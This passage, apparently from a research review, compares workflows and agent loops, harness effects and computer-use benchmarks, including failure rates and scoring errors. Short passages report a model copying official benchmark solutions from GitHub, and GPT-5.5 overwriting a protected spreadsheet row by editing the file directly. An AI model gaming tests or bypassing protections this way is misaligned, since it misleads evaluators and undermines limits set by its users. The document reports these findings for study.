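Newer models have the same problem. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined public results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, for five systems with five runs per task. They treated the earliest run as the recorded score. In 68 of the 180 recorded passes, the system failed at least one of the other four runs. This was true of 13 of the 47 passes by Claude Opus 5.5 and 21 of the 43 by Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026.

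The researchers also repeated tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five. When passing scores changed on repetition, they fell on average, as expected if the recorded run was partly lucky. A single successful demonstration is likely to overstate an agent's ability for the same reason.

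Measurements of reliability are noisy too. Sediqin and colleagues classed each run as a pass, a partial success or a failure. Sonnet 4.6's results differed between runs on 25% of the 87 tasks. When they reran a random 50 of the 87 with the same settings, the figure was 46%.

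## Fixed pipelines and free-running agents compared on the same tasks

Runs vary partly because the model makes different choices along the way. A workflow with a fixed sequence of steps leaves the model fewer choices, which should make its results more consistent than an agent's, but not necessarily better. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that give both designs the same problems. Many of these experiments use software repair tasks, where tests can score the result.

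### Agentless and its rivals in 2024

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) examines whether repairing software requires an agent. An agent at the time could take 30 or 40 turns on one issue. The paper argues that models had trouble choosing among the many possible actions and rarely recovered from misleading feedback. In its fixed pipeline, the model does not choose the order of steps.

1. **Locating.** Code shows the model the project's folder structure and asks which files probably need changes, and a text-similarity search adds candidates. The model then sees an outline of the top three files, picks the relevant functions, reads those in full and names the places to edit. Code samples this last answer four times.
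2. **Repairing.** The model writes ten candidate fixes for each of the four answers, 40 in all.
3. **Validating.** The model writes 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug, and code keeps the most common one that does. Code then keeps the fixes that break the fewest existing tests, removes those that fail the new test, and submits the most common fix that remains.

Xia and colleagues compared this pipeline's results with published results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from the same collection as SWE-bench Verified. The open-source systems below all used GPT-4o.

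| System | What picks the next step | Issues solved (of 300) | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Code | 96 | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | The model | 92 | not given |
| Moatless | The model | 74 | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent | The model | 55 | $2.53 |

Agentless had the highest score of any open-source system, solving only four more issues than AutoCodeRover-v2. Several closed commercial agents did better. MentatBot, which also used GPT-4o, solved 114 issues, and the leader, CodeStory Aide, solved 129. Outsiders couldn't check how those systems worked, and at least one commercial system in the comparison used an earlier version of Agentless. The result shows that a simple pipeline could compete with agents when both used 2024 models. OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

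The pipeline's own check was weak. The pipeline produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 issues, but the human developers' fix passed only 94 of those tests. If no candidate fix passes the new test, the pipeline's code ignores that test and relies on the existing ones.

GPT-4o could do considerably more in other scaffolds. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five open-source coding systems, all using GPT-4o, on the same 300 issues. The best system solved 147. Together the five solved 184, but only 52 issues were solved by all five. Some of the difference between systems is probably luck, since even one system solves different issues on different runs. Still, a developer who tested the model in a single scaffold would have underestimated it.

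### Minimal loops

By 2025 some developers were removing scaffolding from agents instead of replacing agents with pipelines. The best-known example is mini-swe-agent, the command-line scaffold of about 100 lines introduced earlier. *DCAS* (2026) reports that mini-swe-agent solved more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified with a strong model, and concludes that scaffold complexity matters less as models improve. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, cites the same score but treats the conclusion as a hypothesis still to be tested. The caution is justified, because Agentless's 32% came from an older model and a different set of issues, so the gap between the two scores can't be attributed to design alone.

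The Nemotron experiment described earlier avoids that problem by using the same model and the same issues for both approaches. The agent loop beat a version of Agentless by about eight percentage points, a much smaller lead than in the headline scores.

Leaving the model in charge is not enough by itself, because results also depend on the agent scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran OpenAI's o4-mini on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds. At low reasoning effort, the model solved 54% of the tasks in SWE-agent, which is designed for programming, and 6% in a general-purpose scaffold.

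SWE-bench Verified has since become much less useful for such comparisons, and OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the problems had also appeared in leading models' training data.

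Leaked answers can favour agents in particular. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to a successor to the benchmark. With internet access, one leading model copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. A pipeline like Agentless can't copy solutions this way because it has no tool for browsing GitHub. Some of the agents' lead in older comparisons could come from this copying, although nobody seems to have measured how much.

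Dan and colleagues then ran three models in three agent scaffolds on 642 repaired tasks with the internet blocked. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, success rates in the best and worst scaffolds differed by less than two percentage points, while Inkling's ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Overall, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of task 32%. Token use varied more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the Pi scaffold and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. But all three scaffolds let the model choose its steps, so this experiment can't show how a fixed pipeline would have performed.

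### Nineteen tasks with one model

In the broadest comparison from 2026, *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on 19 tasks in finance, planning, mathematics, health and other areas. For each task they wrote a fixed workflow, then gave the same tools to a ReAct loop and let the model decide the order. They also tried a single model call with no tools. In the table, scores run from 0 to 1 and costs are for 100 examples.

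| Task | Fixed workflow | Agent loop | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports (FinQA) | 0.75, $0.12 | 0.32, $0.95 | 0.62, $0.14 |
| Applying tax rules (RuleArena) | 0.50, $1.01 | 0.15, $3.49 | 0.11, $0.68 |
| Tasks in medical records (MedAgentBench) | 0.87, $0.64 | 0.69, $0.65 | 0.00, $0.22 |
| Working out dates (BBH) | 0.84, $0.28 | 0.93, $0.99 | 0.52, $0.10 |
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 0.52, $4.75 | 0.56, $7.03 | 0.11, $3.50 |
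| **Average of all 19** | **0.64, $0.70** | **0.56, $1.66** | **0.47, $0.44** |

The fixed workflow scored higher on 12 tasks and the loop on seven, mostly by small margins. The loop's failures often began with a badly formed tool call. The loop also cost more on every task, on average more than twice as much.

This is good evidence that a well-made workflow can beat an ordinary loop on a well-defined task. It is weaker evidence about control flow itself, because the researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning their workflows, while the loop had a default prompt that omitted everything they had learned about how to do each task. Some of that knowledge also helps when it is written into a prompt. When they tuned the prompt for the single call, its average rose from 0.47 to 0.56, level with the loop. Without instructions that suggested a procedure, the tuned prompts averaged only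 0.50. A loop whose prompt contained the same procedures might have closed part of the gap.

Better tools also helped the loop. On eight of the tasks, Kumar and colleagues had a model study records of earlier runs and design new tools, each handling one recurring piece of reasoning. With these tools, the loop averaged 0.54, almost equal to the handwritten workflows' 0.55. But it cost $11.17 per 100 examples, compared with $0.49 for the workflows, largely because of one expensive task about basketball contracts.

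A model can also write the fixed sequence. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and revised workflows for the same eight tasks, and its best set averaged 0.76. That average is somewhat inflated because the best of several versions was chosen using the same examples on which it was scored. On a few tasks, Gemini also found that ordinary Python could solve the puzzles without any model calls, a result that reflects the nature of those puzzles more than the merits of workflows.

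A stronger model might change the ranking. *OOPMAS* (2026) presents a system in which a model writes a new workflow for each question, and compares it with AFlow, which searches for one good workflow in advance and uses it for every question. With the weak GPT-5-nano, the fixed workflow scored 65.4% and the improvised ones 51.0%, because the model's improvised code was unreliable. With GPT-5.2, the improvised workflows scored 92.4%, about 27 points more than the fixed one. OOPMAS's own developers ran this test, and their model plans before each run instead of after each step. Still, the reversal fits the idea that structure helps most when the model is weak. In *DFT-Agent Bench* (2026), a set of materials-physics simulations, added scaffolding similarly helped in some areas where the plain model scored low, and helped less where it already did well.

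If both designs work, the choice between them may depend on cost. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared an agent with conventional scripted automation on one healthcare process. The two were equally reliable, but the agent cost $0.187 per report and the script $0.030. The process used a single web portal with a fairly stable layout, which suits a script. The researchers did not fully test changing layouts, which might have favoured the agent.

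### A research tool that outgrew its workflow

Lance Martin, a developer who built an open-source tool for web research, describes the opposite experience in detail. In 2023 he found agents frustrating because models called tools unreliably and had small context windows. So the first version of his tool, released in late 2024, was an orchestrator workflow. One model call split the user's request into report sections. Workers then researched and wrote all the sections in parallel, and code joined the results. Martin avoided tool calling for reliability.

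Within months, models became much better at calling tools, and many services became available through MCP, the standard for connecting tools to models. Martin's workflow could use neither improvement. It also split every request into sections, even when that was a poor way to research the question. The reports were sometimes disjointed because the workers wrote without access to each other's work.

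Martin replaced the workflow with a group of agents that could call tools and plan their own research, but each agent still wrote its own section. The reports remained disjointed until he moved all the writing to a single step at the end, which used the combined research. This version scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, a test of research reports, which put it in the top ten at the time. He considered that close to the performance of systems trained with reinforcement learning.

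The account explains well how an assumption about weak models can remain in code after the models have improved. It is limited as a measurement because Martin gives no scores for the two earlier versions, and the available models improved between them. The final version still has some fixed structure, since its code puts the writing after the research, as Tongyi's Heavy Mode does. Martin made the reports less disjointed mainly by choosing a better fixed order for those two stages, while leaving the research itself to the agents.

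### The bitter lesson

Martin draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton argues that 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In computer vision, a standard example, researchers spent decades hand-designing the features a program should look for in an image, such as certain arrangements of edges. These worked until neural networks had enough data and computing power to learn better features directly from the pixels.

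Applied to agents, the argument is that coding in the steps people use for a task helps at first, while models can't plan well. As models improve, the code still restricts them to those steps, so the product gains less from each new model than a simpler product would. Pierre-Carl Langlais, who classed Manus as a workflow, makes this case against scripted systems and expects models trained on whole tasks to replace them. Martin takes a more practical rule from a talk by Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, which is to add the structure that current models need and remove it later.

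In *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, Atharva Raykar finds the same trend in coding products. Early assistants searched the code themselves and put the passages they found into the prompt. Newer ones, including Claude Code and Codex, give the model a search tool and let it decide what to look for. When OpenAI released GPT-5 Codex, it cut its coding program's built-in instructions from about 300 lines to 100. These changes show what developers believe about newer models and are consistent with Ji's experience at Manus, but they don't measure how much the removed parts had limited the products' performance.

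The analogy is also imperfect because Sutton wrote about methods that improve as researchers apply more computing power. A company that calls someone else's model benefits from that computing power whether it uses a workflow or an agent, since a better model also reads referrals and writes summaries better within a fixed sequence. The argument is strongest where the sequence itself limits the result, as in Martin's first version, and has little force where the right order is known and never changes. Raykar accepts this for tasks that need no series of actions, such as sorting records into categories, and expects retries and other safeguards to remain in ordinary code however good models become.

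*The Flowchart Is Dead*, from the market research firm Forrester, makes a similar division. Forrester's analysts had coined the word "agentish" for flowcharts with a few model calls that vendors sold as agents. They now think the case for such designs is weakening in coding, research and some computer use, where results are easier to check. They say flowcharts still dominate in finance operations, supply chains and customer service. They also point to files such as AGENTS.md, where a company writes procedures and rules for an agent to read. The model can then follow the usual order but depart from it when a case requires, which helps when the usual route is blocked but is dangerous if a step must never be skipped.

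### Moving steps back into code

Will Larson, a software executive, first thought that a model with tools could handle any workflow, but he changed his mind after a very small task. *Building an internal agent* describes a chat channel at his company, Imprint, where programmers posted proposed code changes for review. People often forgot to mark finished changes as merged. Larson wrote a prompt that told a model to read the last ten messages, look up each proposed change on GitHub, and add a "merged" symbol to the finished ones.

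It mostly worked, but the model sometimes put the symbol on a change that had not been merged, and then nobody reviewed that change. Even occasional errors made the symbol useless because people could no longer trust it. GitHub records whether a change has been merged, and a few lines of code can read that record without a model.

Larson's team added a setting that determines whether a model or a script coordinates a task. The script has the same tools as the model and can still call a model for steps that need judgment. Every new task starts with the model coordinating. If it proves too slow or unreliable, an engineer has Claude Code turn the prompt into a script, which almost always works on the first attempt. In *What can agents actually do?*, Larson writes that a model should never enforce an important rule, because ordinary code can do so without fail.

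Larson's example is one team's experience, reported without error rates or a named model. A newer model might well make the mistake less often, but even a very low error rate would be worse than code that simply reads the status. Every step in Larson's task was known in advance and had one correct result, whereas Martin couldn't know in advance how best to research the next user's question.

Larson's order of work also reduces the harm from a wrong guess. A team that begins with an agent can watch real runs and script the parts that repeat, instead of having to imagine the task's branches before writing a script. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically at one organisation. It turns patterns that recur in agents' runs into fixed workflows that need no model calls, and people review the final code. Over eight months, cost fell by more than 70% while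 the volume of work doubled. Those figures come from ordinary operation without a comparison group, so other changes may account for part of the saving. The method would help less where most cases are new.

### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

Although the differences between coding scaffolds are small, results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, show that scaffolds can matter for strong models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's newest model in two scaffolds in September 2026, according to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and replaces the record with a shorter version when it grows too long, a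 process called compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for about $26,100 | 98.6% for about $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% for about $40,700 | 99.9% for about $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% for about $38,200 | 98.0% for about $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% for about $49,800 | 96.7% for about $23,500 |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's. It did better in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort, and at lower cost. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra's 62.7% is the comparable figure, and it is still a very large improvement.

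OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism in July, using Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the official harness tested Sol in conditions it hadn't learned to handle. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

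Neither harness contains a flowchart for the games. In the notation used earlier for Tongyi DeepResearch, the agent's next thought and action become:

τ_t, a_t ~ π(· | g(H_{t−1}))

The added function *g* stands for whatever the scaffold does to the history before the model reads it, such as deleting old messages or summarising them. Changing the harness changes *g*. A flowchart would instead fix the next step with a rule written in advance:

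next step = f(current step, its result)

With a better *g*, the model still chooses every move, but it also has access to its reasons for the earlier ones. The same *g* works for every game, whereas *f* would need to contain someone's knowledge of how to play each one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, also treats the context manager and the control loop as separate parts of a scaffold.

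Context handling can still steer a model, because a summary that omits a rule of the game will lead to worse moves. *You don't need long context* (2026) includes a compaction prompt meant to prevent such losses. The model is supposed to stop work and write down its progress, exact values, failed attempts and remaining plan, separating verified facts from assumptions. The scaffold then clears the conversation and continues from this recap. Code triggers the recap, but the model decides what goes into it and what to do next.

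A scaffold can also affect how a model approaches a problem without setting the order of its steps. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied agents that reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 read images at a rate of 3% in one scaffold and 62% in another. It would have scored perfectly if the best scaffold for each task had been chosen in hindsight. Choosing in hindsight exaggerates the benefit, because a lucky run makes a scaffold look better than it is, but the difference in image reading is too large to be noise.

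## Computer use: how a model operates a screen and how often it fails

The coding agents in these comparisons work with text, but much office software can't be operated that way. An old expenses portal, for example, may have no API, so an agent has to use it through the screen, as people do. In computer use, a model controls the mouse and keyboard based on images of the screen. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could do this, and OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that works in a web browser.

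Conventional scripts can also click through a program, but they usually depend on the layout staying the same. A model can look for a button that has moved, though it can also click the wrong one. Tests from 2026 show in reasonable detail how often runs fail and why.

### One action at a time

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on small pieces of web pages. One page shows three small tables, for orders, invoices and payouts, that look almost identical. The task is to filter the invoices for late payments in euros. The first action might go like this.

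1. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction and a record of any earlier actions.
2. The model finds the payment-status menu in the middle table and writes a tool call, such as a left click 640 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 410 from the top.
3. Software moves the mouse pointer to that spot and clicks.
4. After a short pause, the scaffold takes a new screenshot. It shows the open menu, and the model can now click "Late".

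The model then has to set the currency and click the "Apply" button for the invoices table. If it stops before that last click, the screen may look right, but the filter has not taken effect and the run fails.

Grounding is the step of turning a description such as "the payment-status menu for invoices" into a position on the screen. Models have become much better at it. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding targets in dense professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 92.7% for the new model and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

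A screenshot shows only part of what matters. If s_t is the full state of the computer, including saved files and hidden settings, then each action a_t leads to a new state according to

s_{t+1} ~ T(· | s_t, a_t)

T gives the probability of each possible next state, because the same click can have different results if a page loads slowly or a notification appears. The model has to infer s_t from a screenshot, including whether a file was saved or a form went through.

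Some scaffolds let a model send several actions per screenshot. This saves a lot of time, but the model can't check the result of one action before the next one runs. In tests of Claude Opus 4.8 on long tasks, batching actions this way cut the average number of rounds from about 191 to 103, and the success rate rose by two percentage points.

### Pixels, page structure and direct calls

A web page also exists as text. Browsers produce an accessibility tree, a list of the page's buttons, fields and labels that screen readers for blind users rely on. A scaffold can give this list to the model, which then names an element instead of estimating coordinates. A scaffold can also draw a numbered mark on every element in the screenshot. Browser Use, the open-source program that Manus used at launch, also gives the model the page's underlying code and a wider set of tools.

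Guan and colleagues ran the same 2,910 tasks with each method. The figures are the percentage of tasks completed within 20 steps.

| Model | Pixels only | Numbered marks | Accessibility tree | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 87.1 | 89.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9 | 78.5 | 83.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5 | 54.4 | 77.0 | 78.8 |

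Access to the page structure helped the weaker models a lot. GPT-5 mini scored 34 points lower when it had only screenshots. GPT-5.4, which reads screenshots well, did slightly better without the page structure. Browser Use had an unfair advantage because it could take up to four actions per step.

The best method also depended on the page. GPT-5.4 scored 86.1% with pixels and 81.6% with the tree on clean pages, but 72.6% with pixels and 82.3% with the tree on moderately cluttered ones. On drag-and-drop tasks, Browser Use averaged 29.7%, compared with 57.4% for pixel control. The code for a planning board, for example, lists the cards, but moving one still requires a real mouse gesture.

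A direct API call avoids the screen. A request that names invoice 1042 and its new status can't update the wrong table. But someone has to provide the API and give the agent permission to use it. Many products now combine screen control with API calls, and *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for agents that can both operate the screen and call tools.

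Models also look for ways around the visible interface without being told to. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between those and the visible interface. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Someone working in the spreadsheet program would probably have noticed that the row was protected. The two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs, so warnings and limits that exist only on the screen offer weak protection.

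### How a small error spoils a run

If the first click in the invoice task lands on the orders table, the model could open a menu with the same options, pick "Late" and "EUR", and apply the filter. Every screenshot would look like progress, but the model would have filtered the orders instead of the invoices.

A model can read the screen correctly and still fail because the screen changes before its action arrives. One task in *OSWorld 2.0* involves a hotel booking page with a moving pop-up advertisement. The model finds the close button and works out the right coordinates for state s_t, but the button has moved by the time the software applies the click. A faster response might fix this, but more accurate perception wouldn't.

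Slow pages cause a similar mismatch. The scaffold in those tests waits three seconds after each action. If a page takes five seconds to load, the next screenshot still shows the old page, and the model may treat the click as failed and click again. The second click might submit a form twice or hit whatever has just loaded in that spot. Longer pauses would help, but waiting already made up 13.9% of the actions the researchers analysed.

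A misread field is harder to catch because nothing on the screen changes. If the model reads €38 on a receipt as €33, the expenses form accepts either number. In a reimbursement task, agents read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted claims, but some had wrong fields or incomplete supporting documents.

None of these errors has to make a run fail, since the next screenshot often contains a clue to the mistake, but agents make poor use of these clues. In Guan and colleagues' tests, 55.8% of failed runs ended with the model repeating the same action. On the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, recovering from and repairing mistakes made up less than 7% of every model's activity.

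Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for the earliest decisive error in 122 failed runs on five benchmarks. Bad plans and missing checks outnumbered wrong clicks and other execution errors. A long run gives an agent many chances to plan badly, but clicking is still a problem because a single awkward control can stop a run whose plan was fine.

### Sliders, splitters and date pickers

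*ComponentBench* tests interface elements in isolation, covering 97 types from simple buttons to calendars and text editors. A human operator performed each task twice to provide a reference. The median task took the operator two steps, and the average time was 4.8 seconds.

| Type of element | Average success of six models |
|---|---|
| Drag and drop, movable panels | 47.7% |
| Sliders and other precise settings | 59.4% |
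| Advanced editors | 61.9% |
| Dates and times | 71.2% |
| Checkboxes, menus and other fixed choices | 86.3% |
| Commands and navigation | 91.6% |

Some of the elements that are hardest for models take a person only a gesture or two. Models succeeded on 24.4% of tasks that involved resizing a table column, 38.3% of those with a divider between two panes, and 39.9% of those with a range slider. The researchers found no element that was hard for people and easy for models.

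An automatic classification of 8,864 failed runs helps explain the pattern. In 20.2% of them, the model found the right slider or meter but kept overshooting and undershooting the right value until it ran out of steps. In 19.9%, it lost something temporary, such as an open menu or a text selection, before using it. In 11.6%, it didn't make the final click on "Save" or "Apply", and in 11.2% it chose the wrong target. These shares are rough, and when a language model classified the failures of a single system, wrong targets were the most common failure, at 31.6%.

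Models that worked from pixels did even worse on crowded pages. Moderate clutter lowered their success rate by 14.3 points, and compact spacing lowered it by 13.6. With the accessibility tree, the losses were 0.2 and 4.5 points.

Even successful runs were slow. The fastest combination of model and method took 3.7 times as long as the human reference. The researchers tried Claude Opus 4.6 only on a harder set of 912 tasks. Working from pixels, it completed 65.4% of them, averaging 67 seconds on tasks that took the person about seven.

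The models probably perform better in real products than in these tests, which mostly used general scaffolds instead of the developers' own computer-use tools and screenshots that didn't show the mouse pointer. Stronger models have also appeared since. But short tasks make an agent look more reliable than it would be in a longer workflow. By the p^n formula, an agent with an 80% success rate on each of five critical controls would have a 33% chance of completing the workflow, before accounting for planning errors.

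### OSWorld and its scores

OSWorld, from XLANG Lab, has been the standard test of desktop control since 2024. A typical task is to add a researcher's citation counts to a spreadsheet or to make Times New Roman the default font. As *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains, each task consists of an instruction, a saved copy of a virtual computer with the right files and windows open, and a script that checks the computer at the end. The agent receives screenshots and sends clicks and keystrokes. It passes if the final state is correct, regardless of the steps it took.

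OSWorld has 369 tasks, though on its *OSWorld* page XLANG Lab allows developers to leave out eight that depend on Google Drive and often fail during setup. The median task takes a person about two minutes. According to XLANG Lab, users reported around 300 problems despite more than 400 hours of checking before the first release. Those reports led to a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified.

| Model or system | Score | Basis |
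|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 14.9% | Original tasks, screenshots only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 72.7% | Developer's figure |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 78.7% | Developer's figure, OSWorld-Verified |
| Claude Fable 5 (August 2026) | 86.0% | One official run, OSWorld-Verified |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent (2026) | 90.2% | Official results, OSWorld-Verified |

The first score comes from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only* page. LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended* page lists 22.0% for the same model in a more generous setting. The Opus 4.6 figure is also from LLM Stats. R&D World (2026) reports GPT-5.5's score from OpenAI's launch material and Anthropic's own figure of 85.0% for Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is close to the official result in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the benchmark team's records. The repairs mean that the older and newer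 scores aren't strictly comparable, but they can't account for a rise from 15% to 86%.

The tracking site gentic.news gives the human baseline as 72.4%. Leading models have scored higher, but this is less impressive than it sounds because people presumably failed many of these two-minute tasks for reasons other than difficulty, such as instructions that didn't specify exactly what the script would check.

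The scripts that grade OSWorld runs also make mistakes. Dong and colleagues audited 57 runs that had been recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently checked the disputed cases and a sample of the others. The agent had completed the task in eight of the runs, and the task was impossible in two, one of which concerned the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. These ten runs give an error rate of 17.5%, although with so few runs audited the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 29%.

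An agent with a recorded score of 80% would gain roughly three points if 14% of its failures were really successes. The audit covered only failed runs, so it couldn't find runs that a script had wrongly passed.

### Tasks that take an hour or more

*OSWorld 2.0* appeared in June 2026, when the original OSWorld was close to saturation. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours each. In one task, the agent has to submit an expenses claim. It reads the company's guide, matches receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, played by another model, before it submits anything.

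Scripts check the result against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, and a language model judges a small part of the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, charts the full-completion rate, which is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full-completion rate of zero.

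In the benchmark's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8 came first, fully completing 20.6% of tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8%. It had reached 83.5% on the original OSWorld. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and did not improve when allowed more steps. On tasks shorter than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24%. No model in the comparison completed a task longer than 163 minutes.

The length of a task only partly explained its difficulty. Of the tasks that a person could do in under half an hour, 11.1% were easy for the models and 44.4% were hard. The models struggled with moving pop-ups and with checking whether an edited video looked right. METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, are therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do on a screen.

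Several developers have since published higher scores. The table follows a tracker run by Steel.dev, which notes who ran each test and how.

| System | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran it, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors, June version |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August version |
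| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline tasks of the August version |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August version with changed tasks and grading |

Astra's 72.6% can't be compared with Opus 4.8's 20.6%, because Astra's score includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work without an internet connection, while Opus 4.8's counts only finished tasks. The other systems on the tracker with partial scores between 66% and 73% have full-completion rates of 28% to 32%, where those are known. Astra's full-completion rate could well be about 30%, though the offline tasks may be easier or harder than the whole set. The evidence on speed is firmer, as Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 75 and scored lower.

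Anthropic's 41.7% also calls for caution. Vellum, a software company, quotes Anthropic's table, which gives Opus 5 a full-completion rate of 39.6% under the same changed conditions, but Snorkel AI's run of that model produced 31.4%. That eight-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark. The August version of the benchmark also has different tasks and grading from the June one, so some of the improvement since Opus 4.8 may come from changes to the test. On the more comparable results, the best systems in autumn 2026 finish about a third of these tasks.

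### Live websites

*OSWorld 2.0* runs its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. This keeps the test repeatable, since real sites change their layout and block automated visitors. The scores therefore leave out the failures that layout changes and blocking will cause for users.

Dong and colleagues examined 23 failed runs on AssistantBench, which asks agents questions that they must answer from the open web, and found that the website or search engine was at fault in five. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo, tried Google, and ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep programs out. The researchers found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, where code checks the records in a business system.

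Dong and colleagues count the restaurant search as a broken task, which is fair to the model, but the user still doesn't get a restaurant. A corrected benchmark score better describes the model's ability, while the uncorrected score may be closer to what a customer experiences.

Scoring errors can be just as large on simulated sites. On WebArena, a set of self-contained test websites, the checker rejected acceptable work in five of 23 failed runs, including one in which an agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. Open access to the web can inflate scores instead, because an agent may find a benchmark's answers online, as happened with the coding tests. The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, but an error of this size matters when two agents differ by only a few points.

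### The same task again

Most of these scores come from one run per task, or an average of a few. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3, a scaffold for computer use, with GPT-5 ten times on the same OSWorld tasks, changing nothing between runs. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time, so about 42% succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

In a separate set of three runs, the same agent succeeded 57.6% of the time on average and solved 45.4% of tasks in all three. If every task had the same chance of success, it would have solved only 0.576³, or 19%, in all three. The failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, which the agent almost never solves, while it solves others quite reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 showed the same pattern.

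The researchers then changed one condition at a time. The table shows the share of tasks that worked in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 in Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
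| Up to five retries with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The cosmetic changes included a new wallpaper, a larger or smaller mouse pointer, different icons and a dock on another side of the screen. None of them affected how the programs worked. Claude's drop was statistically significant, but the other two were small enough to be due to chance.

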